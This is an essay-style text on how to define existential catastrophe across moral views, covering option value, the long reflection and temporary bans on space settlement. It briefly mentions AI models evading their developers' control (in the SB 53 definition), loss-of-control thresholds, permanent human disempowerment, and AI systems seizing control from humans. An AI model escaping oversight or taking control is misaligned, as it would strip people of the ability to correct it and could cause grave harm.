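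An evaluative definition instead gives people a common question. Each can list the events that would be catastrophes by their own values, and they can compare lists. But it works poorly as the text of a prohibition. Suppose the three sign a treaty against "any event that destroys most of the value of the future". The total utilitarian thinks they have banned the childless pact, while the suffering-focused thinker may think they have banned settling the galaxy. The misunderstanding would emerge when someone was first accused of a breach, and the judge would have to choose between their moral theories. With a descriptive text, those who disagree can at least refuse to sign. A descriptive definition is therefore safer for a law, but the label "catastrophe" would prejudge what the parties dispute, so a plainer word such as "extinction" would be fairer.

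### How large must the loss be?

Any definition that refers to a "large" or "drastic" loss has a cut-off, and rules that rely on the cut-off can go badly wrong. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi test it with an example in which small terrorist groups can make weapons that might kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural diversity and make government permanently more authoritarian, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

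Let V be the value of the future without the world government if humanity survives. Without the government, the expected value is 0.99V. With it, humanity is sure to survive, but the future is worth only 0.95V, so creating the government reduces expected value by 0.04V. MacAskill and Assadi divide this effect into a gain of 0.01V from the lower risk, which they call existential impact, and a loss of 0.05V from the worse future, which they call trajectory impact. Maxipok counts only the gain, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, and so implies that the government should be created. If the future under the government is worth 0.95V, creating it would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

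With Sagan's 500 trillion future people, the 1% risk has an expected loss of 5 trillion lives, while the 5% loss is equivalent to 25 trillion. A cut-off that gives full weight to the first loss and none to the second is itself a value judgment. It also doesn't obviously serve any of the three views. On a narrow person-affecting view, the government lowers present people's well-being by 5% for the rest of their lives to spare them at most a 1% risk of early death. A strict negative utilitarian sees no gain in preventing a painless extinction, and would object even more if the authoritarian government made people suffer.

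A cut-off would do little harm if almost all possible futures were either excellent or nearly worthless. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful in that situation. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this is the case, because a permanent dictator might want anything from the best society to the worst, and different groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently. They propose also considering "grand challenges", meaning events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world government would clearly qualify. But 0.1% is a threshold too, and people with different values would still disagree about which decisions reach it and whether those decisions make the future better or worse.

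### The values behind the definitions

Cremer and Kemp (*Democratising Risk*, 2024) object more broadly that the study of existential risk has built one group's morality into its central term. They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, and strong longtermists think that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future.

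Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is Bostrom's own list of existential risks. Besides extinction, it includes failing ever to reach "technological maturity", a condition close to the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". On this list, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress belongs in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They also cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey in which 90% of the respondents from a transhumanist association were men. They grant that an unpopular view may be true, but think it risky to rely on a single view.

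They concede that the definitions in terms of potential and expected value are, in theory, neutral among values. In practice, they think, writers still take potential and value to mean space settlement and advanced technology, and the neutral wording makes this harder to see. Bostrom is at least open about the values in his definition. They also argue that Ord's plan is circular. In that plan, humanity first reduces existential risk to a minimum and only then holds a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is, but nobody can tell whether a risk threatens that potential before deciding what it is. They also ask how severe, permanent and probable a loss has to be, since researchers cannot repeat one another's assessments without agreed answers.

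Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity, which is that people can identify some threats before they agree on an ideal. Almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options at once. But this reply covers only the clearest cases. A transhumanist may see slowing technological progress as a threat, while someone else may see it as a precaution.

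MacAskill and Assadi deny that strong longtermism depends on total utilitarianism or even on being neutral about risk, and say that a wide variety of moral views support it. Cremer and Kemp consider the case for such broad support weak so far. They argue that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but that this does not mean those theories place most of what matters in the distant future.

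The formula shows that the charge is partly right. Greaves's definition does not say what value is, so someone who thinks extinction terrible for reasons unrelated to total well-being can use it. But its benchmark is partisan, because it works only for those who think a painless end to humanity would be very bad. The criticism therefore applies to the expected-value definition, even though that definition mentions neither technology nor the number of future people.

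Arepo (2022) strongly favours total utilitarian views but makes a related complaint in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, arguing that the usual definitions of existential catastrophe are biased towards such views. On these definitions, a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies has suffered an existential catastrophe if it could have spread across the universe. So if everyone on Earth came to reject the total view and therefore stayed, their change of mind would count as a catastrophe. The term "suffering catastrophe" has the opposite bias, because on a sufficiently negative view it could apply to a universe of happy people who occasionally feel a moment's melancholy for their ancestors. Arepo recommends naming particular scenarios, such as the systematic oppression of animals, and stating which population ethics lies behind any broader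 term.

Cremer and Kemp propose that scientists study the causes of global catastrophes and of extinction, while philosophers and the public debate whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good. This would prevent some confusion. For example, the media often report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, though he means something much wider. But the two sets of questions can't be kept separate when someone has to choose a policy, as Cremer and Kemp partly accept. Scientists might establish that the world government would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but people would still have to judge whether that was worth the sacrifices involved.

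### Deaths and dollars in the law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security), gives officials two definitions to apply. It defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is much narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's meaning, and it avoids the disputable word "premature". It defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". "Harm" is a value word, and "set back" implies that civilisation has a right direction. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money.

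The vagueness of these terms matters less because the Act does not use them to prohibit anything. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to committees of Congress within a year and then every ten years, with expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. A total utilitarian and a negative utilitarian could both use that report.

California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, is much more exact. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control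 of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

Checking whether more than 50 people were killed or injured takes no moral judgment, but the legislators had to make moral judgments when they decided what to count. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage correspond to $20 million per person, and a serious injury counts as much as a death. Animals count only as property. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone both qualify, and the definition gives no extra weight to the loss of future generations. In these respects it resembles a person-affecting view, although the legislators need not have held one.

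People with any of the three views could still support the law, because they all have reasons to oppose mass killing and theft. Like the federal Act, SB 53 mainly requires information. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Its threshold for catastrophe is also far below anything irreversible on the scale of a civilisation. Legislators could make the definition precise and widely acceptable partly because they left out the disputed outcomes.

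The meaning of a fixed threshold also changes over time. Arepo discusses a common threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, and notes that the world economy had grown to about two and a half times its size in 20 years. A $10 trillion loss would therefore have been about two and a half times as large, relative to the economy, at the start of that period. Covid-19 probably passed both thresholds, but Arepo was unsure whether people who study such risks treat it as a global catastrophe.

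*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses $1.4 billion, the highest economic threshold in a US national risk assessment, to mark where an AI incident becomes a national event. Its researchers also looked in the literature for a numerical definition of existential catastrophe, their upper boundary, but found none, so they drew that line for illustration only.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replaces the single scale with a list of separate endpoints: recoverable disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent human disempowerment, and extinction. It treats the number of deaths as an inadequate measure of severity, since people could lose control of their future without dying. Researchers with different values could work together to estimate the probability of each endpoint. They would disagree about a policy that made one endpoint less likely and another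 more likely. A total utilitarian might accept a greater risk of permanent disempowerment to reduce the risk of extinction, while a suffering-focused thinker might do the reverse.

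## Keeping options open as a neutral criterion

A treaty could forbid any act that permanently closes off choices, rather than list bad outcomes, and leave later, wiser people to decide what to do. A total utilitarian who hopes people will settle the galaxy and a suffering-focused thinker who dreads it could both sign, each expecting later people to agree with her after more thought. They can disagree about the value of the future as long as they agree that nobody should decide the matter yet.

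### Waiting to learn

Environmental economists worked out the reasoning in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, in which case a good policy will generally restrict the project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who evaluate such projects by replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

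Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Developed land stays developed. If she leaves it, she learns at the start of the second period what the land is worth in either condition, and then picks the better use. Let P be the second-period benefit of preserved land and D that of developed land, both uncertain at first. A planner who fixes everything in advance expects the larger of E[P] and E[D], where E stands for the average over what might happen. A planner who waits expects E[max(P, D)]. Option value is the difference:

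E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The value of keeping options open is never negative, because someone who waits can always do what she would have chosen in advance, and sometimes she will find something better to do. Some economists call it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that is tied to people's dislike of risk and can be negative.

In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, keeping a forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain very valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, a binding promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average, and waiting to find out before choosing is worth 230.

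The OECD stresses that waiting is worthwhile only if people can learn something in the meantime. A forest planner, for example, can send botanists to look for useful plants. People could likewise learn some things that matter for space settlement, such as whether settlers could govern themselves or whether machines can suffer. But the three moral views also disagree about whether happiness can make up for suffering, and it is unclear what discovery would settle that. Someone who thinks moral questions have no answers to discover will expect little from waiting, except that people's attitudes may change.

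The forest research also suggests that option value may matter less than what people value in the first place. The OECD describes an estimate for Costa Rica's tropical forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much weight to give the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### The long reflection

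Ord and MacAskill apply similar reasoning to the whole human future. In Ord's plan, which Cremer and Kemp call circular, people make sure existential risk stays low before they begin the Long Reflection. They then avoid bold steps that could fix the course of the future, such as remaking human biology, until they are confident about what they want.

In an interview that *Quotes about the long reflection* reproduces, MacAskill says that people disagree deeply about the purpose of civilisation, and he looks for an aim that all sorts of value systems could support. He proposes a period in which extinction risk is close to zero, technology is far more advanced than now, and people refrain from moving to the stars for tens of thousands of years. The online encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection* lists other suggested lengths, from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

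People who hold a narrow person-affecting view have little reason to want such a long wait. Everyone alive today would probably die before it ended, and some would die sooner because new medicines would arrive later. The wider range of options would benefit later people, whose interests the narrow view leaves out. Someone with this view might support a 20-year pause to protect her children, but she has no comparable reason to support a 20,000-year pause.

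### Trusting the people who will decide

Suppose settling space has a 60% chance of turning out well, with a value of 100, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, with a value of −200. Never settling has a value of 0. Settling now has an expected value of 60 − 80 = −20. If people wait until they know how settling would turn out, and settle only if it would turn out well, the expected value is 60.

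Now suppose later people would settle anyway in 90% of the bad cases, perhaps because they profit from it or don't care about whoever suffers. Waiting is then worth 60 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 200 = −12, and never settling is the best choice. In general, if later people settle in a share g of the good cases and a share b of the bad ones, waiting is worth 60g − 80b. If they never miss a good case, waiting beats a permanent ban when b is below 75%. If they do no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth −10.

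Fisher's formula can't produce a negative number because he assumes that whoever chooses in the second period wants the same things as the planner in the first. This assumption is reasonable for a planner who reviews her own decision a few years later, but much less so when the two choosers live thousands of years apart.

The problem arises even if the later deciders are neither foolish nor selfish. Suppose that by waiting, people learn which of three futures settlement would bring. There is a 30% chance that everyone would be happy, a 40% chance that 99% would be happy and 1% miserable, and a 30% chance that most would be miserable. A total utilitarian might value these futures at 100, 98 and −200, and a suffering-focused thinker at 10, −100 and −1,000. Both value staying at home at 0. After learning the facts, total utilitarians will settle in the first two cases, and suffering-focused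 thinkers only in the first.

| Who judges the value of waiting | Total utilitarians decide later | Suffering-focused thinkers decide later |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 69 | 30 |
| Suffering-focused thinker | −37 | 3 |

The total utilitarian prefers waiting to a permanent ban no matter who decides later. The suffering-focused thinker prefers waiting only if people who share her view will decide, and even then she gains little. They differ even though both use the same probabilities and all the later deciders are conscientious and well informed. If the suffering-focused thinker suspects that most people are closer to the total view than to hers, she will see an agreement to let future generations choose as a slow way of losing the argument.

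### Does survival preserve a useful option?

Some philosophers use option value to argue for preventing extinction. Extinction is permanent, whereas if humanity survives, later people can choose not to settle space if they conclude that doing so would be terrible. On this argument, even someone who doubts that the future will be good should want humanity to survive, so that better-informed people can decide.

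Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept this argument but think it adds only moderately to the case for preventing extinction. They expect later people to know more and have better conditions for moral thought. Even later people with partly different aims might serve ours better than we could. If we care only about X, and later people care equally about X, Y and Z, they may still produce more X because they understand the universe much better.

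But to turn down settlement for moral reasons, later people would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, enough unselfishness to resist strong economic incentives, and enough coordination that no group set off on its own. If they had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of these four conditions, they would refrain in 41% of the bad cases, and waiting in the worked example would be worth about 13. At 70%, they would refrain in only 24%, and waiting would be worth slightly less than zero.

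Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that people good enough to refrain from settling space would probably have settled it fairly decently anyway. In their example, which uses made-up numbers, the future is equally likely to belong to good or indifferent actors, and the correct moral view is equally likely to focus on suffering or to balance happiness and suffering. On the suffering-focused view, settlement by indifferent actors is worth −100 and settlement by good actors −10. On the balanced view, the figures are −5 and 100. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good actors who discover that the suffering-focused view is correct will not settle space, which turns the −10 into 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 remains because the indifferent actors settle regardless.

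DiGiovanni agrees that option value does little to support preventing extinction. He adds that if humanity settles space before it has thought carefully, the distances between civilisations could make it very hard for them to cooperate in preventing suffering or pursuing any other moral aim. AI systems that take control from humans could also cause extreme suffering, and nobody would then be able to reconsider. He also thinks humanity's survival makes it more likely that malevolent or indifferent rulers will gain permanent control.

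The two sides disagree more about what careful thought would lead people to want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect later people's preferences to overlap with, or be unrelated to, those we would have after ideal reflection, but seldom to oppose them. They conclude that settlement would be good in expectation on most views that care about welfare, though not on strongly suffering-focused ones. DiGiovanni thinks that any long-lasting civilisation will probably be biased towards existence and growth. Its members could be refined versions of present-day people and still accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness. This possibility is more damaging to the neutral proposal than the danger of wicked rulers, because it would remain even if the long reflection went as planned.

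*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of the objection. A commenter on the post imagines machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips, and says it would hardly reassure anyone if they first reflected at length on whether to make the paperclips green or blue. The commenter thinks the argument from option value works best when the person making it is also the one whose options stay open.

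The same post quotes Gloor, who thinks the argument makes people follow a suffering-focused morality in the case where it is least needed, when thoughtful altruists are already in charge. He still gives option value some weight because people might later find, for example, that failing to act in space allows more suffering than acting does.

These objections mostly concern the claim that survival is enough to keep options open. They do less to weaken the case for delaying space settlement. If early settlers would soon be beyond anyone's influence, as DiGiovanni fears, that is a reason to stop them from leaving until people have thought further.

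### Counting options

Almost every act closes some options and opens others, so a rule against closing off options needs a way to compare the options lost with those gained. Starting a space settlement removes the option of leaving the galaxy untouched but creates many options for the settlers. The rule might still be neutral if the people applying it could measure both without asking how good the options were.

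Pattanaik and Xu (1990) tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, starting from three plausible axioms. First, all sets with a single option rank equally, because none of them offers a choice. Second, having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them. Third, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their ranking.

Suppose humanity can stay on Earth, settle Mars or settle Venus. By the first axiom, having Earth as the only option ranks equally with having Mars as the only option. By the third axiom, the two still rank equally when Venus is added to both, so Earth and Venus together rank equally with Mars and Venus. Repeated swaps like this show that any two sets of the same size rank equally. The second axiom ranks a pair above a single option, and the third extends this to larger sets. Pattanaik and Xu therefore found that under these axioms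 the only way to judge freedom is to count the options, a principle they called naive.

Counting options gives full weight to options that are nearly identical. A humanity that can settle Mars in red rockets or in blue ones has two options, and so does a humanity that can settle Mars or stay at home, though most people would say that the second has a more serious choice. Anyone can also increase the count by describing an option more finely, for example by treating each possible launch date as a separate option.

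Counting future options would also favour total utilitarians. A universe can be empty of people in only a few ways, but a settled galaxy could take more forms than anyone could list, so a ban on settlement would remove far more options than a ban on dying out. Many of the extra options would be horrible, yet the power to run a billion torture chambers would add as much to the count as the power to found a billion universities.

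One repair is to give more weight to options that differ more from one another. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) examined several ways to do this without relying on people's preferences. He found that the outcome depends crucially on how one measures the distance between options, and that each proposal he considered led to an impossibility result.

The three moral views would disagree about how far apart the options are anyway. In the earlier example, a total utilitarian values a galaxy where everyone is happy at 100 and one where 1% of people are miserable at 98, so she could treat them as nearly the same option. A suffering-focused thinker would consider the first good and the second bad.

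One could instead count only the options that a reasonable person might choose. This would exclude the torture chambers, but somebody would have to decide which preferences are reasonable. If wanting humanity to end through the childless pact is reasonable, a ban on the pact removes an option that matters. Calling that preference unreasonable would settle the dispute against a follower of Narveson before any options are counted.

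People seem to share a simple idea of freedom. In an experiment in several countries, reported in *Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.), a large majority of participants ranked sets of options by size when asked how much freedom each set offered. They used very different rules when asked how the same sets affected welfare. Economists usually judge a set by its best option, so extra options matter only if someone will choose them. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* goes further and argues that freedom of choice has no value in itself. People who agreed that a ban reduced humanity's freedom could therefore still disagree about whether that was a loss.

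### Who would enforce the wait?

While people reflect, someone has to stop everyone from doing anything irreversible. Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that this would require a world government. Societies often change through many small choices that influence one another, and within a few decades the combined changes can become so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive. A country can build its towns around cars, for instance, without ever making a single decision to do so. Hanson thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive control than preventing nuclear wars, asteroid strikes or pandemics.

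He also expects that after generations in a static society devoted to discussing values, many people would come to see that society as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. A policy intended to protect humanity's options would then have eliminated most of them.

Hanson criticizes a broader plan than the one Ord proposes. Ord wants people to be confident about their aims before they take bold steps that could lock in substantial aspects of the future, and these aspects need not include town planning. He is also wary of world government, because it could lead to global totalitarianism or make bad values permanent. He guesses that humanity could become secure with only the binding international rules needed to prevent one or two countries from endangering everyone. This narrower plan would need much less control, but the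 signatories would have to agree on which aspects of the future are substantial. A conservative might include the decline of religion, and an environmentalist the loss of wild places.

Even the minimum needed to keep options open may be demanding. Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Creating either would itself be one of the momentous choices people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected.

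Ord cannot easily drop the demand for security, because a long reflection can succeed only if people survive it. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out in each century, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving 1,000 years. In the worked example, waiting that long would be worth about 21 instead of 60. For humanity to have an even chance of surviving a million years, the risk would have to fall below about one in 14,000 per century.

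### Permanent and temporary bans

A permanent ban on settling space would also break a rule against closing off choices. Similarly, in the OECD's forest example, a promise to preserve the trees forever was worth 40 less than waiting. The OECD notes that waiting is always better than such a promise if clearing might prove the better use, because someone who waits can still decide to preserve.

A supposedly permanent law is usually easier to undo than a settlement, because a parliament can repeal a statute but nobody can recall ships that left a century ago. So a permanent ban normally closes options only for as long as people keep it. The exception is a ban enforced by a single world authority that has no rivals and holds no elections, which comes close to the regime Hanson fears.

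Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi propose measures of this kind. These include an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources beyond Earth, and reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, particularly those on space resources and the rights of digital beings. A treaty with such a clause expires on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. They also suggest international agreements to delay artificial general intelligence and give people more time to deliberate.

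People can support a temporary ban whether or not they trust the later deciders. In the first worked example, settling now is worth −20, which is worse than waiting whether the later deciders are trustworthy (60) or would settle in 90% of the bad cases (−12). In the example with three futures, settling now is worth about 9 to the total utilitarian and −337 to the suffering-focused thinker, and both prefer waiting, whoever decides later. They disagree only if a lasting ban is also possible, because the suffering-focused thinker would then choose it unless she trusted the later deciders.

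The agreement depends on the numbers. A total utilitarian who gave settlement a 95% chance of going well would value settling now at 85 and waiting for certainty at 95. She would refuse to wait if she thought the delay had more than about a one in ten chance of ending civilisation, or would put enough galaxies out of reach. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate policy, where delay avoids committing money irreversibly but may allow irreversible warming.

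The parties would also have to decide how to end the ban, and no procedure treats them all alike. If the ban continues until everyone agrees to lift it, one suffering-focused government could keep humanity on Earth indefinitely, which is Hanson's worry about vetoes. If the ban lapses unless everyone agrees to renew it, one government that favours settlement could end it. Majority voting avoids both vetoes but favours whichever moral view is more popular at the time of the vote.

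Repeated renewals favour the advocates of settlement, because they need to win only once. If a ban comes up for renewal every 20 years and has a 10% chance of lapsing each time, the chance that it lasts 1,000 years is about one in 200. A suffering-focused thinker could reasonably expect a reauthorisation clause to lead eventually to settlement. She might still accept the clause if she expected the delay to bring better safeguards, or people more concerned about suffering.

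Governments can make the end of a ban depend on conditions as well as dates. Ben Abdallah and Lasserre (2008) study a temporary ban on logging in a forest where an endangered species lives, which sacrifices timber revenue to prevent or delay the species' extinction. Officials can count the animals before they let the loggers back in. The parties to a ban on space settlement could similarly require evidence about the settlers' likely welfare, or a tested method of stopping abuses in distant colonies. They would find it much harder to specify what would show that people had become wise enough to choose, because each side would tend to see agreement with its own view as a sign of wisdom.

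## Settling space

People who sign a temporary ban on settling space may disagree completely about whether settlement would be a catastrophe. Suffering-focused thinkers may consider settling the galaxy an irreversible catastrophe, while total utilitarians may think the same of never settling it.

### Why nobody could undo it

A base on Mars that depends on supplies from Earth closes when the supplies stop. A settlement that grows its own food, makes its own spare parts and raises its own children can carry on whether or not people on Earth approve. A government could still send soldiers to Mars within months, but not to a planet around another star.

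Suppose people launch a probe at half the speed of light and regret it ten years later. The nearest star is about four light years away, so a probe sent there has already arrived. If the probe is heading further, a faster one travelling at 60% of the speed of light would need another fifty years to catch it. A radio message would reach it in ten years, but would work only if the builders had designed the probe to respond.

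Probes that copy themselves would be even harder to stop. A video script by Rational Animations, which draws on a paper by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, describes how people could take Mercury apart to build solar collectors, then use about six hours of the Sun's energy to send self-copying probes to as many as four billion galaxies. If the number of probes doubled at every stop, there would be about a billion after thirty stops, and any probe that missed a recall could start the process again.

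Staying on Earth is easier to reverse than settling space, because people who stay can still leave later. But if humanity dies out before anyone leaves, staying is just as permanent as settling.

### What a year of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost when settling space is delayed. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10^13 stars, and supposes that ten billion people could live around each. That makes 10^23 people at a time. If each lives for a century, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. If people used the stars to power computers that ran simulated minds, he puts the loss at about 10^29 lives per second.

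Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide at least minimally good conditions. Suffering-focused thinkers can answer that people often have the means to prevent misery and don't use them, as factory farming shows.

Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians should put safety first, even though the figures seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only a tiny share of the possible lives. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

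Delay also puts galaxies out of reach, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that people could still influence the "affectable universe". In his model, its radius is about 16.7 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.7 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that this relative loss is what matters, and that it is too slow to justify a desperate rush.

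Sandberg and the ethicist Asher Soryl give a figure that is close to Ord's estimate, though it sounds more urgent. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, they calculate that three galaxies move out of reach every year, and with them about a billion potentially habitable planets. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the yearly loss is about one in seven billion.

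These estimates assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as standard cosmology predicts. Recent results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to trace how the universe has expanded, cast some doubt on that. The American Physical Society reports that the acceleration may have peaked about two billion years ago and slowed since. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find compelling evidence that dark energy, the presumed cause of the acceleration, is decaying. In one model, they find support, at 93.8%, for a future change that might end in the collapse of the universe.

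Bamonti (2026) argues more cautiously, in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, that the data count against the standard history of expansion but do not establish that a changing form of dark energy exists, because a different theory of gravity could produce the same history as changing dark energy. Predicting which galaxies will be reachable requires extrapolating the expansion into the future, and the prediction may depend on which explanation is right.

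Neither a fading of the acceleration of the universe's expansion nor an eventual collapse would overturn Bostrom's conclusion. If the acceleration fades, galaxies will move out of reach more slowly, and we will lose fewer of them by waiting than Ord estimated. A collapse would limit the time available, but if it were ten billion years away, a year's delay would use up only one part in ten billion of it.

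Bostrom also gives people with person-affecting views a reason to settle space quickly. On such views, he says, the harm of extinction is comparable to that of world poverty and disease if nobody alive today will survive to use the distant resources. But he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that new medicine will keep some living people alive long enough to benefit enormously from settlement, and a delay of 100 years could deprive them of that benefit.

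### Spreading ecosystems

Some people want humanity to settle space for the sake of nature rather than future people. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, its researcher Andrea Owe argues in *Greening the universe* that humanity's long-term goal should be to establish thriving ecosystems across the cosmos, and that preventing catastrophes matters partly because it makes this possible.

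Her argument combines three ethical positions: distant places and times matter as much as near ones, people should do as much good as possible, and the good is the flourishing of ecosystems, a view called ecocentrism. An ecocentrist who rejected the first two could be content with protecting the forests and oceans on Earth. Someone who accepted the first two but cared about well-being instead of ecosystems would have an argument close to Bostrom's.

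An ecocentrist such as Owe and a total utilitarian might both support expansion into space but disagree about how to use the planets. On Bostrom's estimates, a star that powers simulated minds supports 10^15 times as many lives as one with ten billion biological people around it. A total utilitarian would therefore see a forested planet as an enormous waste of starlight, while an ecocentrist would be appalled if settlers destroyed the forest to build computers. GCRI's researchers have written papers with Owe that take no position between ecocentrism and utilitarianism, since both sides want to prevent global catastrophes, but they could hardly avoid taking a position in a plan for using a galaxy.

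### Conflict, weapons and scale

Torres argued in a 2018 paper that colonising space would probably cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Settlers around different stars would change, biologically and culturally, until they barely understood one another. No central authority could keep the peace, because its messages and forces would take years or centuries to arrive. Each civilisation would have to guess whether the others meant to attack, and might decide to strike first. Torres concluded that people should delay or prevent settlement.

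Distance also makes war difficult, since an invasion fleet would take decades to arrive and its target might have little worth stealing. But fear can be enough of a motive for attacking. If a settlement ten light years away fired a projectile at 99% of the speed of light, its targets could see the launch only about five weeks before impact. Torres's argument gives even a total utilitarian a reason to hesitate about settling space, because a galaxy at war might contain more misery than happiness.

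In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that large-scale expansion into space makes catastrophe on Earth more likely. For example, a technology that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. He also expects independent settlements in the solar system to become rivals of Earth. He would limit space activity to uses that make Earth safer, such as arms control. Many of the potential victims in his scenarios are people on Earth, so his argument gives person-affecting thinkers, too, a reason to oppose settlement.

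Suffering-focused thinkers worry that even peaceful space settlement could greatly increase the amount of suffering. As Gloor's scenarios suggest, a small proportion of miserable beings would be an enormous number in a settled galaxy. The essayist Brian Tomasik adds that settlers might create wild animals on other planets without considering their feelings, and that many of them would suffer greatly from predation, disease and early death.

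Staying on Earth would not prevent all such suffering. The draft paper *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* quotes the astronomer Milan Ćirković's remark that if humans stay on Earth and die out, wild animals will go on suffering here and on other habitable planets. This favours settlement only if there are animals elsewhere and settlers would help them.

### Sending microbes to other planets

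Directed panspermia, deliberately sending microbes to lifeless planets, may be possible long before people can travel to other stars. Soryl and Sandberg think a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores would be enough, and that the spores could survive a journey of millions of years. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects small countries and wealthy individuals to be able to afford it very soon.

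Seeding a planet with microbes would be hard to undo. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* mentions a "kill switch" that could destroy the introduced microbes if the planet turned out to have life already. Natural selection would work against such a switch, because microbes whose switch had stopped working would survive and multiply. And if the trouble began when animals evolved billions of years later, probably nobody would be around to use it.

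*The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) begins with the case for spreading life beyond Earth. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but some small stars will shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and possibly rare in the galaxy, humans seem to have a duty to spread it, and should not wait too long, because they may die out first. In Sivula's version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley, the last person alive knows that all other life will end painlessly after her death. She could save fragments of it with some effort, but decides not to. Sivula thinks most people would say she acts wrongly, even though her decision harms no human.

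The case for a seeding mission depends on what is valuable and how common life is. If only humans matter, the mission is mostly a waste of money. If other living things matter and life is rare, it could be immensely valuable. If the galaxy is already full of life, the mission adds little unless life descended from Earth's has special value.

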